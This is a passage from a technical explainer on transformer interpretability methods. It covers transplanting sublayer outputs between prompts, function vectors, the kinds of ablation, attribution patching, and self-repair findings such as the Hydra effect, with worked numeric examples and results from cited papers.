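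A developer who wants to flag doubtful answers for human review can use such a classifier without knowing what its scores measure, if it works on similar documents and questions. Someone who wants to reduce errors by weakening particular feed-forward sublayers needs more than a working classifier, because those sublayers may also supply correct answers.

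## Moving the difference into another prompt

A transplant test changes the model's run, unlike measuring a difference or translating it into words. The researcher records a sublayer's difference on one prompt, inserts that vector in a run on an unrelated prompt, and checks whether the model performs the same operation there. For example, a vector recorded while a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" might turn "China" into "Beijing" in a text that has nothing to do with capitals.

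Moving the difference into another prompt is a test that can fail, since only some vectors make a model name Beijing, whereas reading off a vector's highest-scoring words always produces a list. The recorded difference is the sublayer's output on one input, and trying it in a second prompt also shows whether its effect extends to other inputs.

### From Warsaw to Beijing

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, began with logit-lens readings. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 blocks numbered 0 to 23, France and Paris as an example and then asked for the capital of Poland. At the last token, the top word was "Poland" after blocks 15 to 18 and switched to "Warsaw" at the feed-forward sublayer of block 19 (FFN 19), where it stayed for the remaining blocks. They examined models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters.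 Most showed a similar switch from the question's subject to the answer, and it was sharper in larger models.

They then recorded the output of FFN 19, which in GPT-2 equals the difference across it, and moved it to prompts without any hint of the task. One such prompt repeated the words "table mug free China" and stopped just before the next "China". The model was about to continue the pattern, so its hidden state at the last token represented China. Inserting the vector made "Beijing" the model's top prediction.

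Merullo and colleagues replaced the outputs of FFNs 18 to 23 with the vector, apparently because inserting it once was not enough. They chose that range because it gave good results. The replacement added the vector six times and removed whatever those six sublayers would have added.

They repeated the procedure for two other tasks, each with a vector from a single example:

| Task | Example that supplied the vector | Target word ranked first |
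|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | Poland, Warsaw | 21.3% |
| Uppercasing | brown, Brown | 53.5% |
| Past tense | abolish, abolished | 7.8% |

The vectors also worked on somewhat different kinds of words. The typical rank of the right capital rose from about 10th to 3rd for countries, and from 17th to 4th for US states. The typical rank of the right past tense rose from about 7th to 3rd for regular verbs, and from 6th to 3rd for irregular ones. The uppercasing vector raised the rank of the capitalised word almost every time.

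These ranks come from the mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the target's rank, so first places count heavily. A typical rank of 3rd corresponds to an average of about 0.33. For capitals, the 21.3 per cent of cases in first place contribute 0.21 of that 0.33, so the other cases average about 0.15, equivalent to 6th or 7th place. For past tenses, the same calculation puts the remaining cases between 3rd and 4th. The past-tense vector seems to have moved the right verb close to the top quite regularly, but seldom to first place.

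In 78.7 per cent of the capitals cases, some other word still ranked first. Merullo and colleagues report that the most common failure in individual cases was that the vector had no real effect. On the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, the procedure again strongly affected uppercasing but had smaller positive effects on capitals and past tenses. GPT-J runs attention and the feed-forward module in parallel, which may make a vector from one feed-forward sublayer a less complete record of the step, though this is a guess.

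### Removing feed-forward sublayers

In the same paper, Merullo and colleagues test whether feed-forward sublayers matter specifically for recall. When a model could take the answer from the prompt, removing feed-forward sublayers lowered its performance relatively little, and the vector mechanism seemed to play no part. They conclude that feed-forward sublayers help the model recall facts, while attention copies information from the prompt.

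The contrast between copying and recall supports this kind of division of labour, but not a single reusable vector, because the same contrast would appear if the sublayers looked up each fact separately. The contrast may also arise because recall is more fragile in general. Removing a comparable number of attention sublayers would test this. If the division of labour is real, removing them should impair copying more than recall.

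### How a fixed vector can give different answers

The inserted vector is the same for China as for Poland, so it cannot itself contain the choice between Beijing and Warsaw. If we ignore normalisation and later sublayers, what it adds to a word's score does not depend on the country either. Suppose the scores are as follows when the state represents China:

| | "China" | "Beijing" | "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|---|
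| Score from the state | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Added by the vector | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 8 | 5 |

Here the vector raises both capitals equally, and "Beijing" wins because its score in the state was already higher than that of "Warsaw". In a state that represents Poland and gives "Warsaw" 3 and "Beijing" 0, the same vector makes "Warsaw" win. On this account, the link between China and Beijing was in the state before the insertion, and the vector only moved the model from naming a country to naming a capital. A vector from the Poland prompt might also raise "Warsaw" more than other capitals. If it added 9 to "Warsaw" instead of 5, the model would answer "Warsaw" for China too.

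In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found this kind of division in Pythia-2.8B. When the prompt asked for a capital, some attention heads raised the scores of many cities, by about the same amounts whichever country it named. Other heads raised the scores of facts about the subject even when the prompt asked for something else, such as "basketball" when it asked for Michael Jordan's country. Part of the effect of the feed-forward sublayers was to raise the scores of many answers of the requested kind. The correct answer scored highest because it gained both as an answer of the requested kind and as a fact about the subject.

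The transplant works by addition alone if the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same vector for every country. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this in Llama 2 7B by computing Athens − Greece + China from the hidden states for those words and checking whether the nearest word in the task was Beijing. With unaltered hidden states, the nearest word was correct in 47 per cent of cases. Accuracy rose to 80 per cent when they first transformed the states using the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings. The hidden states therefore do contain the constant step, but mixed with much other information, such as spelling, which could be one reason the transplant only sometimes succeeds.

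Adding a constant vector works less well for other relations. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated 47 relations in GPT-J by mapping the subject's state in an intermediate layer to the final state that predicts the answer. Adding a constant vector reproduced the model's answers less well than multiplying by a matrix and then adding a vector. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, found that adding a vector could not reproduce changes of word form in GPT-J, whereas multiplying by a matrix alone matched the model's answer 90 per cent of the time. This agrees with the low success rate for past tenses, but the evidence is indirect because these maps span most of the model's depth, while the transplant in GPT-2 Medium took place in the last quarter.

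Later sublayers could also complete the operation. Merullo and colleagues' main experiment left little room for this, because FFNs 18 to 23 are all the feed-forward sublayers from block 18 onward, so only attention sublayers and the final normalisation could still act on the vector.

Because the transplant replaces FFN 19's output on the China prompt, it shows what the transplanted vector can do, but not what FFN 19 normally writes when the model is asked about China. Recording FFN 19's output on a question about China's capital and comparing it with the transplanted vector would address that. If the two were very different, the model would have more than one way to get from a country to its capital, and the transplant would have demonstrated only one of them.

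### Vectors that later sublayers must interpret

Work on function vectors shows what happens when more of the model can still respond. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, averaged the outputs of attention heads over prompts with ten worked examples of a task. In GPT-J, they selected the ten heads whose averages did most to restore correct answers when the examples in the prompt were scrambled, and summed those averages into one vector. Adding it about a third of the way up the model, on prompts with no examples, raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent. (They counted only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.)

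One task was to produce antonyms, which adding a constant vector v cannot do by itself. If adding v turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", adding it twice would return to the starting point, so v would have to be zero. A constant change to the word scores fails too, because it would have to raise "small" relative to "big" for one input and do the reverse for the other. Adding the antonym vector still produced the right word 48.2 per cent of the time, so later parts of the model must have used it in a further computation.

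Insertion depth also separates the two explanations, because a vector that prompts later sublayers to perform a task needs many layers above it, while one that adds directly to the word scores does not. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors had almost no effect in late layers. The vectors from Merullo and colleagues' experiments work best there and do little in early layers.

Nadaf found that the best place to insert function vectors was between layers 2 and 8, more than 20 layers before the answer became readable with the logit lens. The vectors usually also worked on differently worded prompts for the same task. In the Gemma models, accuracy on plurals was at least 0.994 even when the wording changed. These results use the best layer and insertion strength for each case, so vectors inserted without this tuning would probably do worse. The vectors also tended to work better on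 tasks the model could already do, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 between accuracy with the vector and accuracy without it.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) derives, for simplified transformers, that a task vector inserted in a prompt without examples acts like a rank-one matrix. The outputs of such a matrix all lie along a single line, so it cannot perform most two-way mappings. In practical models, the vectors for uppercasing produced the correct letter but did not distinguish upper from lower case. This limit does not seem to hold everywhere. Nadaf's vectors for capitalising words reached accuracies between 0.413 and 0.865 in Llama and Gemma models, but at most 0.088 in Mistral models.

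Quite different sets of components can also supply equally effective vectors. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares Todd and colleagues' selection of heads with one based on how far each head's output departs from its average. For one task, the two selections shared two of ten heads, yet the best vector from each scored 0.40. Successfully moving one component's output into another prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on that component in particular.

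### Controls

Merullo and colleagues compared the altered runs with normal ones, which shows that the replacement changed the model's output. But the replacement both removed six outputs and added six copies of a vector. Replacing the six outputs with zeros, a form of ablation, would show how much of the rise of "Beijing" came from the removal alone.

A random vector of equal length tests whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) used this control for a vector meant to make Gemma 2 9B write with analogies. Random vectors left a score for the model's text at about 3.22, while the analogy vector raised it to 3.94. This control is easy to beat because a random vector is nearly perpendicular to almost every direction the model uses.

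A difference from another task is a stricter control than a random vector. The past-tense vector also came from a feed-forward sublayer, so it is a more realistic disturbance. If it raised "Beijing" as much as the capitals vector did, the result would have little to do with capitals. It should be scaled to the same length as the capitals vector, because otherwise the two could have different effects just because one is larger.

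The most informative control for capitals is a vector that only raises the scores of all city names. This vector would succeed completely in the worked example above. If it did equally well in practice, the recorded difference might contain nothing more than a preference for cities.

Todd and colleagues ran a close relative of this test on GPT-J. They projected each function vector onto the vocabulary, where the one for capitals favoured Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then built new vectors that gave the same probabilities to words, matching either the top 100 words or the whole vocabulary, and measured how often each vector produced the right answer:

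| Task | Original vector | Top 100 words matched | All words matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Raising suitable words was enough to achieve much of the original effect for capitals, but matching 100 words achieved almost nothing for antonyms. Todd and colleagues conclude that function vectors contain information beyond the words they favour. The other tasks support this more clearly than capitals do. The capitals results are also erratic, with a spread of 18.5 points around the 58.1 per cent, and matching more words oddly made the vector worse.

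A transplant can also appear to reproduce a specific operation when it reproduces only a general shift. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, using the change in hidden state from replacing one name with another, such as SLIB with JDeveloper, rather than the change across a sublayer. They recorded the change in questions about one property, such as the programming language, and added it halfway up the model in a question about another, such as the developer. They then compared its effect with that of replacing the name in the second question.

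Suppose the real replacement raises "Oracle Corporation" relative to "Java" by 3 in the developer question and by 1 in the language question. A transplant that raises it by 2 in both is wrong by 1 each time. Predicting no change would be wrong by 3 and 1, or 2 on average, so the transplant halves the average error even though its effect is the same in both questions.

Small models gave similar results. In Llama 3.2 1B, transplanted changes removed 49 per cent of the overall error but increased the error in the part specific to each question by 11.4 per cent. Another experiment added the same neutral change, recorded without reference to either property, to both questions. This reduced the question-specific error more than adding random vectors or changes from a different replacement did. The later layers therefore adapted the same vector to each question to some extent, although in the small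 models most of what carried over was the shift common to both questions.

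## Ablating the sublayer: what is removed and what is measured

A transplant shows what a recorded difference can do in another prompt, but not whether the model's output on the original prompt depended on it. Ablation tests that dependence. The researcher runs the model on the original text, removes or replaces one sublayer's contribution, lets the rest of the model run, and compares the output with that of an ordinary run.

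### Removing the difference during the run

In a pre-norm model, there are three ways to remove a feed-forward sublayer's contribution, and all of them produce the same state:

```
set the output to zero      h_next = h_mid + 0        = h_mid
skip the sublayer           h_next                    = h_mid
subtract the difference     h_next = (h_mid + m) − m  = h_mid
```

Every later sublayer then starts from the same state, so the rest of the run is also identical, apart from rounding. Zero ablation therefore removes exactly the vector found by the subtraction.

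The result usually depends on when the difference is subtracted. Subtracting it before the next sublayer runs can change the outputs of later sublayers, while subtracting it from the final state leaves those outputs unchanged.

Subtracting recorded differences is also safe for only one sublayer at a time. Suppose the hidden state is the number 1, one sublayer adds 1 to it, and the next adds twice the value it receives. The ordinary run goes from 1 to 2 to 6, so the recorded differences are 1 and 4. Zeroing both outputs leaves the state at 1. Subtracting both recorded differences gives −1, because the second sublayer now receives 1 and adds only 2, but 4 is still subtracted.

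In a post-norm model, the three operations are not equivalent even for one sublayer. Zeroing the module's output gives Norm(h), while skipping the whole sublayer gives h.

### What to put in its place

Zero is only one possible replacement. Suppose, as before, that a sublayer adds (1, 10) when the subject of a sentence is plural and (1, −10) when it is singular. On a sentence with a plural subject, the common kinds of ablation do the following:

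| Ablation | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | Removes the constant 1 and the plural signal |
| Mean | (1, 0) | Removes the plural signal, keeps the constant |
| Resample, from a random sentence | (1, 10) or (1, −10) | Changes nothing, or signals a singular subject |
| Counterfactual, from the same sentence in the singular | (1, −10) | Signals a singular subject |
| Optimal | The constant vector that harms the output least | Depends on the later sublayers |

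*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favours mean and resample ablation because they delete what varies across a set of texts and preserve what is constant. This helps a researcher isolate one task, such as number agreement, from the general processing every sentence needs. The choice of texts determines what counts as constant. If all the texts had plural subjects, the mean would be (1, 10), and mean ablation would leave the plural signal intact.

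Resampling needs many replacement vectors because the result depends on which text they come from. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced sublayer outputs in a 7-billion-parameter model with outputs from 15 other prompts. On average, the replacements reduced an attention sublayer's own contribution to the predicted word to about zero, but the effect of individual replacements varied widely.

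Counterfactual ablation requires a matching text for every prompt. One can create this text for a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives John an apple by changing only the names, but many tasks have no such swap.

### Where to ablate and what to compare

McGrath and colleagues ablated each sublayer only at the last token. This misses the effect of what the sublayer wrote at earlier positions, such as facts about a person written at the person's name, because higher attention sublayers can still read it. Ablating the sublayer at every position includes that effect, along with any other disruption to the model's processing of the text. Testing every position separately takes a lot of compute, since an 80-block model has 163,840 combinations of sublayer and position on a text of 1,024 tokens.

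The effects of ablating a block's attention and feed-forward sublayers separately need not add up to the effect of ablating the whole block, because removing attention alone also changes the feed-forward sublayer's input, and so probably its output. In a parallel block, where both sublayers read the same input, removing attention would leave that block's feed-forward output unchanged.

The last choice is the outcome. In the running example, the sublayer adds (0, 0, 0.5) to the state (3, 4, 0), which raises the logit of "Warsaw" from 0 to 2.0 while that of "Poland" stays at 1.0. If no later sublayer responds, zero ablation gives:

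| Outcome | Ordinary run | Ablated run |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Warsaw" | 2.0 | 0 |
| Probability of "Warsaw" | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Loss, if "Warsaw" is correct | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| KL divergence from the ordinary run | 0 | 0.46 |
| Top word correct | Yes | No |

These outcomes can conflict. If "Poland" were the correct word, ablation would lower the loss by 1.0, but the divergence would still be 0.46, because it measures how much the probabilities change, whichever word is correct. If other sublayers had already raised the logit of "Warsaw" by 3, ablation would lower it from 5 to 3. The top word would still be correct, and the loss would rise by only 0.11. Accuracy on a task can therefore stay the same even when ablation clearly changes the model's probabilities.

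Logits can change when the probabilities don't, so McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary before they compare runs.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

McGrath and colleagues use three terms from the study of causation to separate what a sublayer contributes itself from what happens because later sublayers respond:

- The total effect is the change in the output when the researcher replaces the contribution and lets every later sublayer respond.
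- The direct effect is the change when every later sublayer is held at its output from the ordinary run.
- The indirect effect is the change when the contribution itself stays in place, but the later sublayers take the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

Ordinary ablation measures the total effect. The direct effect requires a special run in which the researcher overwrites all later outputs with their recorded values, or else a calculation, since direct logit attribution gives the same answer. To show this, let r be the replacement for the sublayer difference d, and keep the notation of direct logit attribution, in which s is the root mean square of the final state h_L. If all other contributions and s stay fixed, then

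```
before:  logit_w = u_w · (g ⊙ h_L) / s
after:   logit_w = u_w · (g ⊙ (h_L − d + r)) / s

direct effect = after − before
              = u_w · (g ⊙ r) / s  −  u_w · (g ⊙ d) / s
              = DLA_w(r) − DLA_w(d)
```

For zero ablation, r is zero, so the direct effect is −DLA_w(d). For example, removing a sublayer that scores 2.0 for "Warsaw" has a direct effect of −2.0. With other replacements, the direct effect is close to −DLA_w(d) only if r's score for the word is near zero.

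This result applies only at the position that predicts the word. A sublayer's output at an earlier token can influence the prediction only through attention, so its direct effect is zero.

The derivation also holds s fixed, although ablation changes it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in the logit when every later sublayer is held in place but the scale moves from s to s′:

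```
change = (s/s′ − 1) · logit_w + (s/s′) · (direct effect with s fixed)
```

Suppose a word's logit is 10 and the direct effect of removing the component is −0.5. If ablation also makes the state 2 per cent shorter, s/s′ is about 1.02 and the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so the final normalisation offsets more than a third of the direct reduction. If s/s′ is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, even though the component's direct contribution to it was positive.

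The choice of replacement affects how often this happens. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2 per cent of tokens on which the head directly helped the correct word most. Zero ablation lowered the scale on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75 per cent and resample ablation on 90.66 per cent. For another head, in the model's last block, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of a word that the head had been promoting. Only the final normalisation could have responded to that ablation, because Pythia runs attention and the feed-forward module in parallel.

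### Four endings to the running example

Let z be the third coordinate of the state. After the sublayer, z is 0.5, or 0 if a researcher removes the sublayer's contribution. The logit of "Warsaw" is four times the final value of z. Suppose there is no normalisation and only one later sublayer, which adds an amount to z that depends on z. In the table, a positive effect of zero ablation means that the logit falls.

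| Later sublayer adds | Logit, ordinary run | Logit, ablated run | Direct loss | Indirect loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 10z | 22 | 0 | 2.0 | 20 | 22 |
| max(0, 0.5 − z) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| −z | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |

If the later sublayer outputs 10z, it amplifies the contribution, and most of the loss from ablation is indirect. If it outputs max(0, 0.5 − z), it adds nothing in the ordinary run but fully replaces the missing contribution after ablation (self-repair). If it outputs −z, it already cancels the contribution in the ordinary run (erasure), so ablation has no net effect.

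The sublayer difference is (0, 0, 0.5) in all four cases, so its length, cosine score, direct logit attribution and effect on the logit lens are also the same. An engineer who measured only the difference could not determine whether removing this sublayer would worsen the result by 22, 2.0 or zero.

Ablating only the earlier sublayer does not distinguish self-repair from erasure either, because the total loss is zero in both cases. The later sublayer's own score for "Warsaw" does distinguish them. When the earlier contribution is removed, that score rises from 0 to 2.0 under self-repair and from −2.0 to 0 under erasure. Ablating both sublayers also distinguishes them, since the logit then falls by 2.0 under self-repair and stays at 0 under erasure. McGrath and colleagues found behaviour resembling both in the model they tested.

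### Why the sum gives no guarantee

Removing a sublayer's change d does not simply subtract d from the final state, even though the final state is a sum that includes d. The computer scientist John Hewitt explains why in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. If all the sublayer outputs from a run are put into a matrix, one per column, multiplying it by a vector of ones gives the final state. Adding a vector v to the state halfway up, where v is −d in the case of ablation, does not just add v to the final state, because every later column may change too. Feed-forward sublayers and normalisation respond non-linearly, and attention also draws on other tokens.

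Hewitt adds that the final state of a network without residual connections can be written as the same kind of sum, with the last layer's output multiplied by one and every earlier output by zero. If the sum alone made transformers predictable, it would make every neural network predictable.

This comparison understates what residual connections contribute. Without them, an early layer has no direct effect. In a transformer, the layer's output at the final position remains a term in the final state, and its direct effect is easy to calculate. But the architecture doesn't determine how large the indirect effect will be. Hewitt accepts that adding vectors to the residual stream often works in practice, and suggests that residual connections may make it easier for training to find functions that pass additions along. But he argues that researchers should justify such methods by their results,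 not the architecture.

### Estimating the result from a gradient

Attribution patching lies between reading the difference and ablating the sublayer. It takes the gradient of the outcome M with respect to the sublayer's output, which gives the rate at which M changes as each coordinate changes, and multiplies it by the planned change:

```
estimated total effect = (r − d) · ∇M
for zero ablation      = −d · ∇M
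```

This resembles direct logit attribution, which multiplies d by a fixed direction from the unembedding. The gradient also includes effects that pass through later sublayers, on the assumption that each one keeps responding at its current rate. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that two forward passes and one backward pass cover all components on a pair of prompts. Zero ablation needs no second prompt, so one forward and one backward pass are enough.

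In the running example, the "Warsaw" logit changes with z at rates of 4, 44, 4 and 0, in the order of the table. For the third, z is at the kink in the function, where software usually takes the slope as zero. Multiplying these rates by 0.5 gives estimated losses of 2.0, 22, 2.0 and 0. The estimate is exact for the three linear cases, including erasure, but misses self-repair because the later sublayer has not yet begun to respond. A gradient from the ablated run, at z = 0, would give the right answer for self-repair, so the estimate can depend on which run supplies the gradient.

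Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the method overlooks important components. One occurs when an attention weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose an attention head attends to only two tokens, whose scores differ by 10, so the first gets a weight of 0.99995. If ablation made the scores equal, this weight would fall by 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0005. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient for the rest of the model fixes this.

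In the other situation, direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If they are 2.0 and −1.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5 per cent gives a total of 0.005, a twentieth of the true value. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. In Pythia-12B, this helped most with three neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if cancellation was the cause. The third had no direct effect, so something else must explain its improvement.

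Attention can also make a component look unimportant when two tokens carry the same information. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves that the gradient for either token's attention score is then close to zero, because lowering one score mostly shifts attention to the other token. The gradient is accurate for a small change to one score, but is little help in predicting the effect of an ablation that lowers both.

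Normalisation seems a less likely cause of the errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared the estimates with exact patching in GPT-2 Small and in a version retrained without layer normalisation. The estimates were no more accurate in the retrained version.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network, meaning that the gradient itself changes as the component's output changes. With δ for the planned change r − d and H for the matrix of second derivatives of M, they write

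```
actual effect = δ · ∇M + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
```

They compute the middle term with one extra backward pass. For large changes, they divide δ into five steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
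|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well for names in some models, but errors on factual prompts remain around half the full range. In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error because the change was too large for the correction to handle. Second derivatives also do not help at a sharp kink. In the self-repair example, the logit is linear on each side of z = 0.5, so the correction is zero and the estimated loss remains 2.0.

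Zhang and Wang also use the ratio of the middle term to the original estimate to flag estimates that may be inaccurate. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

Most of these tests were on attention heads and neurons. Kramár and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that the gradient method may do worse on whole layers, because replacing a whole layer's output is a larger change.

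### When the ablation itself does the damage

Exact ablation still measures the effect of an artificial change. The rest of the model was trained on states that occur in ordinary runs, and an ablated state may be unlike any of them. In the plural example, mean ablation sets the second coordinate to 0, although the sublayer only adds 10 or −10. If a later sublayer responds badly to 0, the measured loss will include the effect of that response as well as the effect of the missing information about number.

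Li and Janson (2024, *Optimal ablation for interpretability*) call the loss of information about the input "deletion" and the harm from misleading or inconsistent replacements "spoofing". To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant vector that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original model's. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is an average over the vectors it might supply, and that average can't be lower than the damage from the best one.

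They compared the methods on attention heads and feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 Small, using the names task. For the median component, the damage from optimal ablation was 11.1 per cent of that from zero ablation, 17.7 per cent of that from resampling and 33.0 per cent of that from mean ablation. A better constant could therefore avoid most of the damage without giving the model any information about the particular sentence. The ranking of components also differed between methods. Rankings from counterfactual ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with those from optimal ablation, 0.825 with those from mean ablation and 0.590 with those from zero ablation.

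*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a method that removes components a task doesn't need. The method needed to keep more components to maintain good performance with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

Li and Janson attribute all the avoidable damage to spoofing, but under zero ablation some of it may come from removing a constant that later sublayers rely on. Suppose a sublayer adds (0, 10) to the state (1, 0) on every text. This constant contains no information about the text, but removing it could disable the model. Its removal raises the first coordinate after RMSNorm from 0.14 to 1.41, a tenfold increase, so every later sublayer receives an input on an unfamiliar scale.

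In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues found a likely example in a four-block, 67-million-parameter model. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active pieces, each detecting one direction in its input and writing one direction to its output. They then examined how the model closes a bracket. After "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547.

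In the last block, removing all but one piece of the attention output reduced this probability only to 0.498. Removing the remaining piece as well essentially destroyed the model's performance. Bushnaq and colleagues call this piece a "bias" and think it probably mainly sets the typical size of the model's internal values, because it strongly influences many later components. They don't think it performs any sophisticated computation.

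Most of this attention sublayer's contribution to this particular task seems to amount to only about 0.05 in probability. Zero-ablating the whole sublayer would nevertheless make the prediction collapse, and someone might conclude from this that the sublayer finds the open bracket. By contrast, removing the attention output one block earlier lowered the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279, so the model still predicted a closing bracket, but no longer the right one. A harsher test also disturbed pieces that the method had classed as unimportant. In that test, the probability of ">" was still below 0.001 when a single piece of this output was spared.

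This result comes from one prompt in a small model, and the explanation for the "bias" is a plausible guess. Replacing that piece with its average over many texts would test that guess. If the model still made the same prediction, it would need only the constant, and mean ablation of the whole sublayer should do much less damage than zero ablation. An engineer who plans to delete the sublayer needs the zero-ablation result, because deletion removes the constant too. But if mean ablation does little harm, the engineer could delete the sublayer and add its average output as a fixed vector, which takes almost no compute.

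## When later sublayers compensate: vocabulary readings compared with ablation

McGrath and colleagues used direct logit attribution and ablation to measure how much each sublayer of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind helps the predicted word. For most sublayers and prompts, ablation showed the smaller effect. The two measures would agree if later sublayers passed every contribution on unchanged. One might even expect ablation to show the larger effect, because it removes both the sublayer's own contribution to the word's score and input that later sublayers may need.

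### The Hydra experiment

The model has 32 blocks and therefore 64 sublayers. The 1,209 prompts were factual statements from the Counterfact dataset with their endings removed, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues measured how every sublayer affected the logit of the model's top word. They measured the direct effect by unembedding the sublayer's output, and the total effect by replacing that output with the sublayer's output on each of 15 other prompts. The total-effect measurements required about 1.16 million ablated runs.

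The two measures agreed well only in the late layers. Ablating early layers had large total effects because later sublayers build on their outputs, even though those outputs had almost no direct effect on the predicted word. Very late layers had almost only direct effects, since little comes after them. Some sublayers in between had large direct effects, but ablating them lowered the logit by much less than expected from those effects.

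To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one sublayer at a time and unembedded the outputs of all later sublayers again. This gave each later sublayer a score in the ordinary run and another in the ablated run. In one example, they ablated attention in layer 18, and the score of attention in layer 20 rose substantially while other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Adding up the changes gives the total compensation:

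```
compensation = Σ (score in ablated run − score in ordinary run),
               summed over all later sublayers
```

For each attention sublayer, they then fitted a straight line to predict the compensation on a prompt from the ablated sublayer's direct effect. At layer 23 the line explained 92 per cent of the variance, more than at any other layer. Compensation can be this predictable even when it restores little of the loss. For example, if a sublayer's direct effects on three prompts were 1, 2 and 3, and later sublayers restored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a line would explain all of the variance although the model had recovered only a tenth of the loss.

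The slope of the line measures how completely later sublayers compensate for the ablation. It was below 1 at all layers past layer 13. McGrath and colleagues estimated that about 70 per cent of the effect was restored in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At that rate, ablating a sublayer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the logit by only 0.6.

The 92 per cent figure comes from ablating an attention sublayer, so it does not show how well a model makes up for a missing feed-forward sublayer. The experiment also covers only factual prompts and only ablations at the last token.

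### Separating self-repair from reduced erasure

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention sublayer that promoted the model's top word, the compensation included both self-repair and reduced erasure. Attention in layer 20 showed self-repair, adding more to the word's logit than it had in the ordinary run. Many late feed-forward sublayers showed reduced erasure. Their scores for the word were negative in the ordinary run and moved towards zero after the ablation.

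McGrath and colleagues distinguished backup attention from reduced erasure by summing the changes in attention sublayers and in feed-forward sublayers separately. Attention accounted for much more of the response when they ablated early layers than when they ablated deeper ones. By layer 22 the feed-forward changes were considerably more predictive than the attention changes, and at layer 23 almost the whole response came from feed-forward sublayers erasing less. The 92 per cent therefore mostly reflects reduced erasure and is weak evidence about backup attention.

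Sorting by sublayer type only approximates sorting by mechanism, because some attention heads erase too. Rushing and Nanda mention copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word that earlier heads have promoted. If such a head subtracts less after an ablation, the attention total rises, as it would if a backup head added more. Checking whether a sublayer's score was negative in the ordinary run helps distinguish these cases.

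However, a negative score does not prove erasure. Rushing and Nanda use the term only when the earlier output causes the later cancellation. A third component could instead cause both the positive and the negative contribution, in which case ablating the source of the positive one would leave the negative one unchanged.

Opposing contributions are very common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions against the predicted word in 18 models and found that the median total was seven times the net contribution. A net contribution of 10, for example, would consist of 80 in favour and 70 against. Oskin counted single feed-forward neurons and single channels of attention heads, so some of these contributions cancel inside one sublayer and do not appear in the change across it. He attributes the opposition mainly to maintaining the residual stream. The totals alone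 cannot show how much of it is a response to earlier contributions.

### Why compensation occurs

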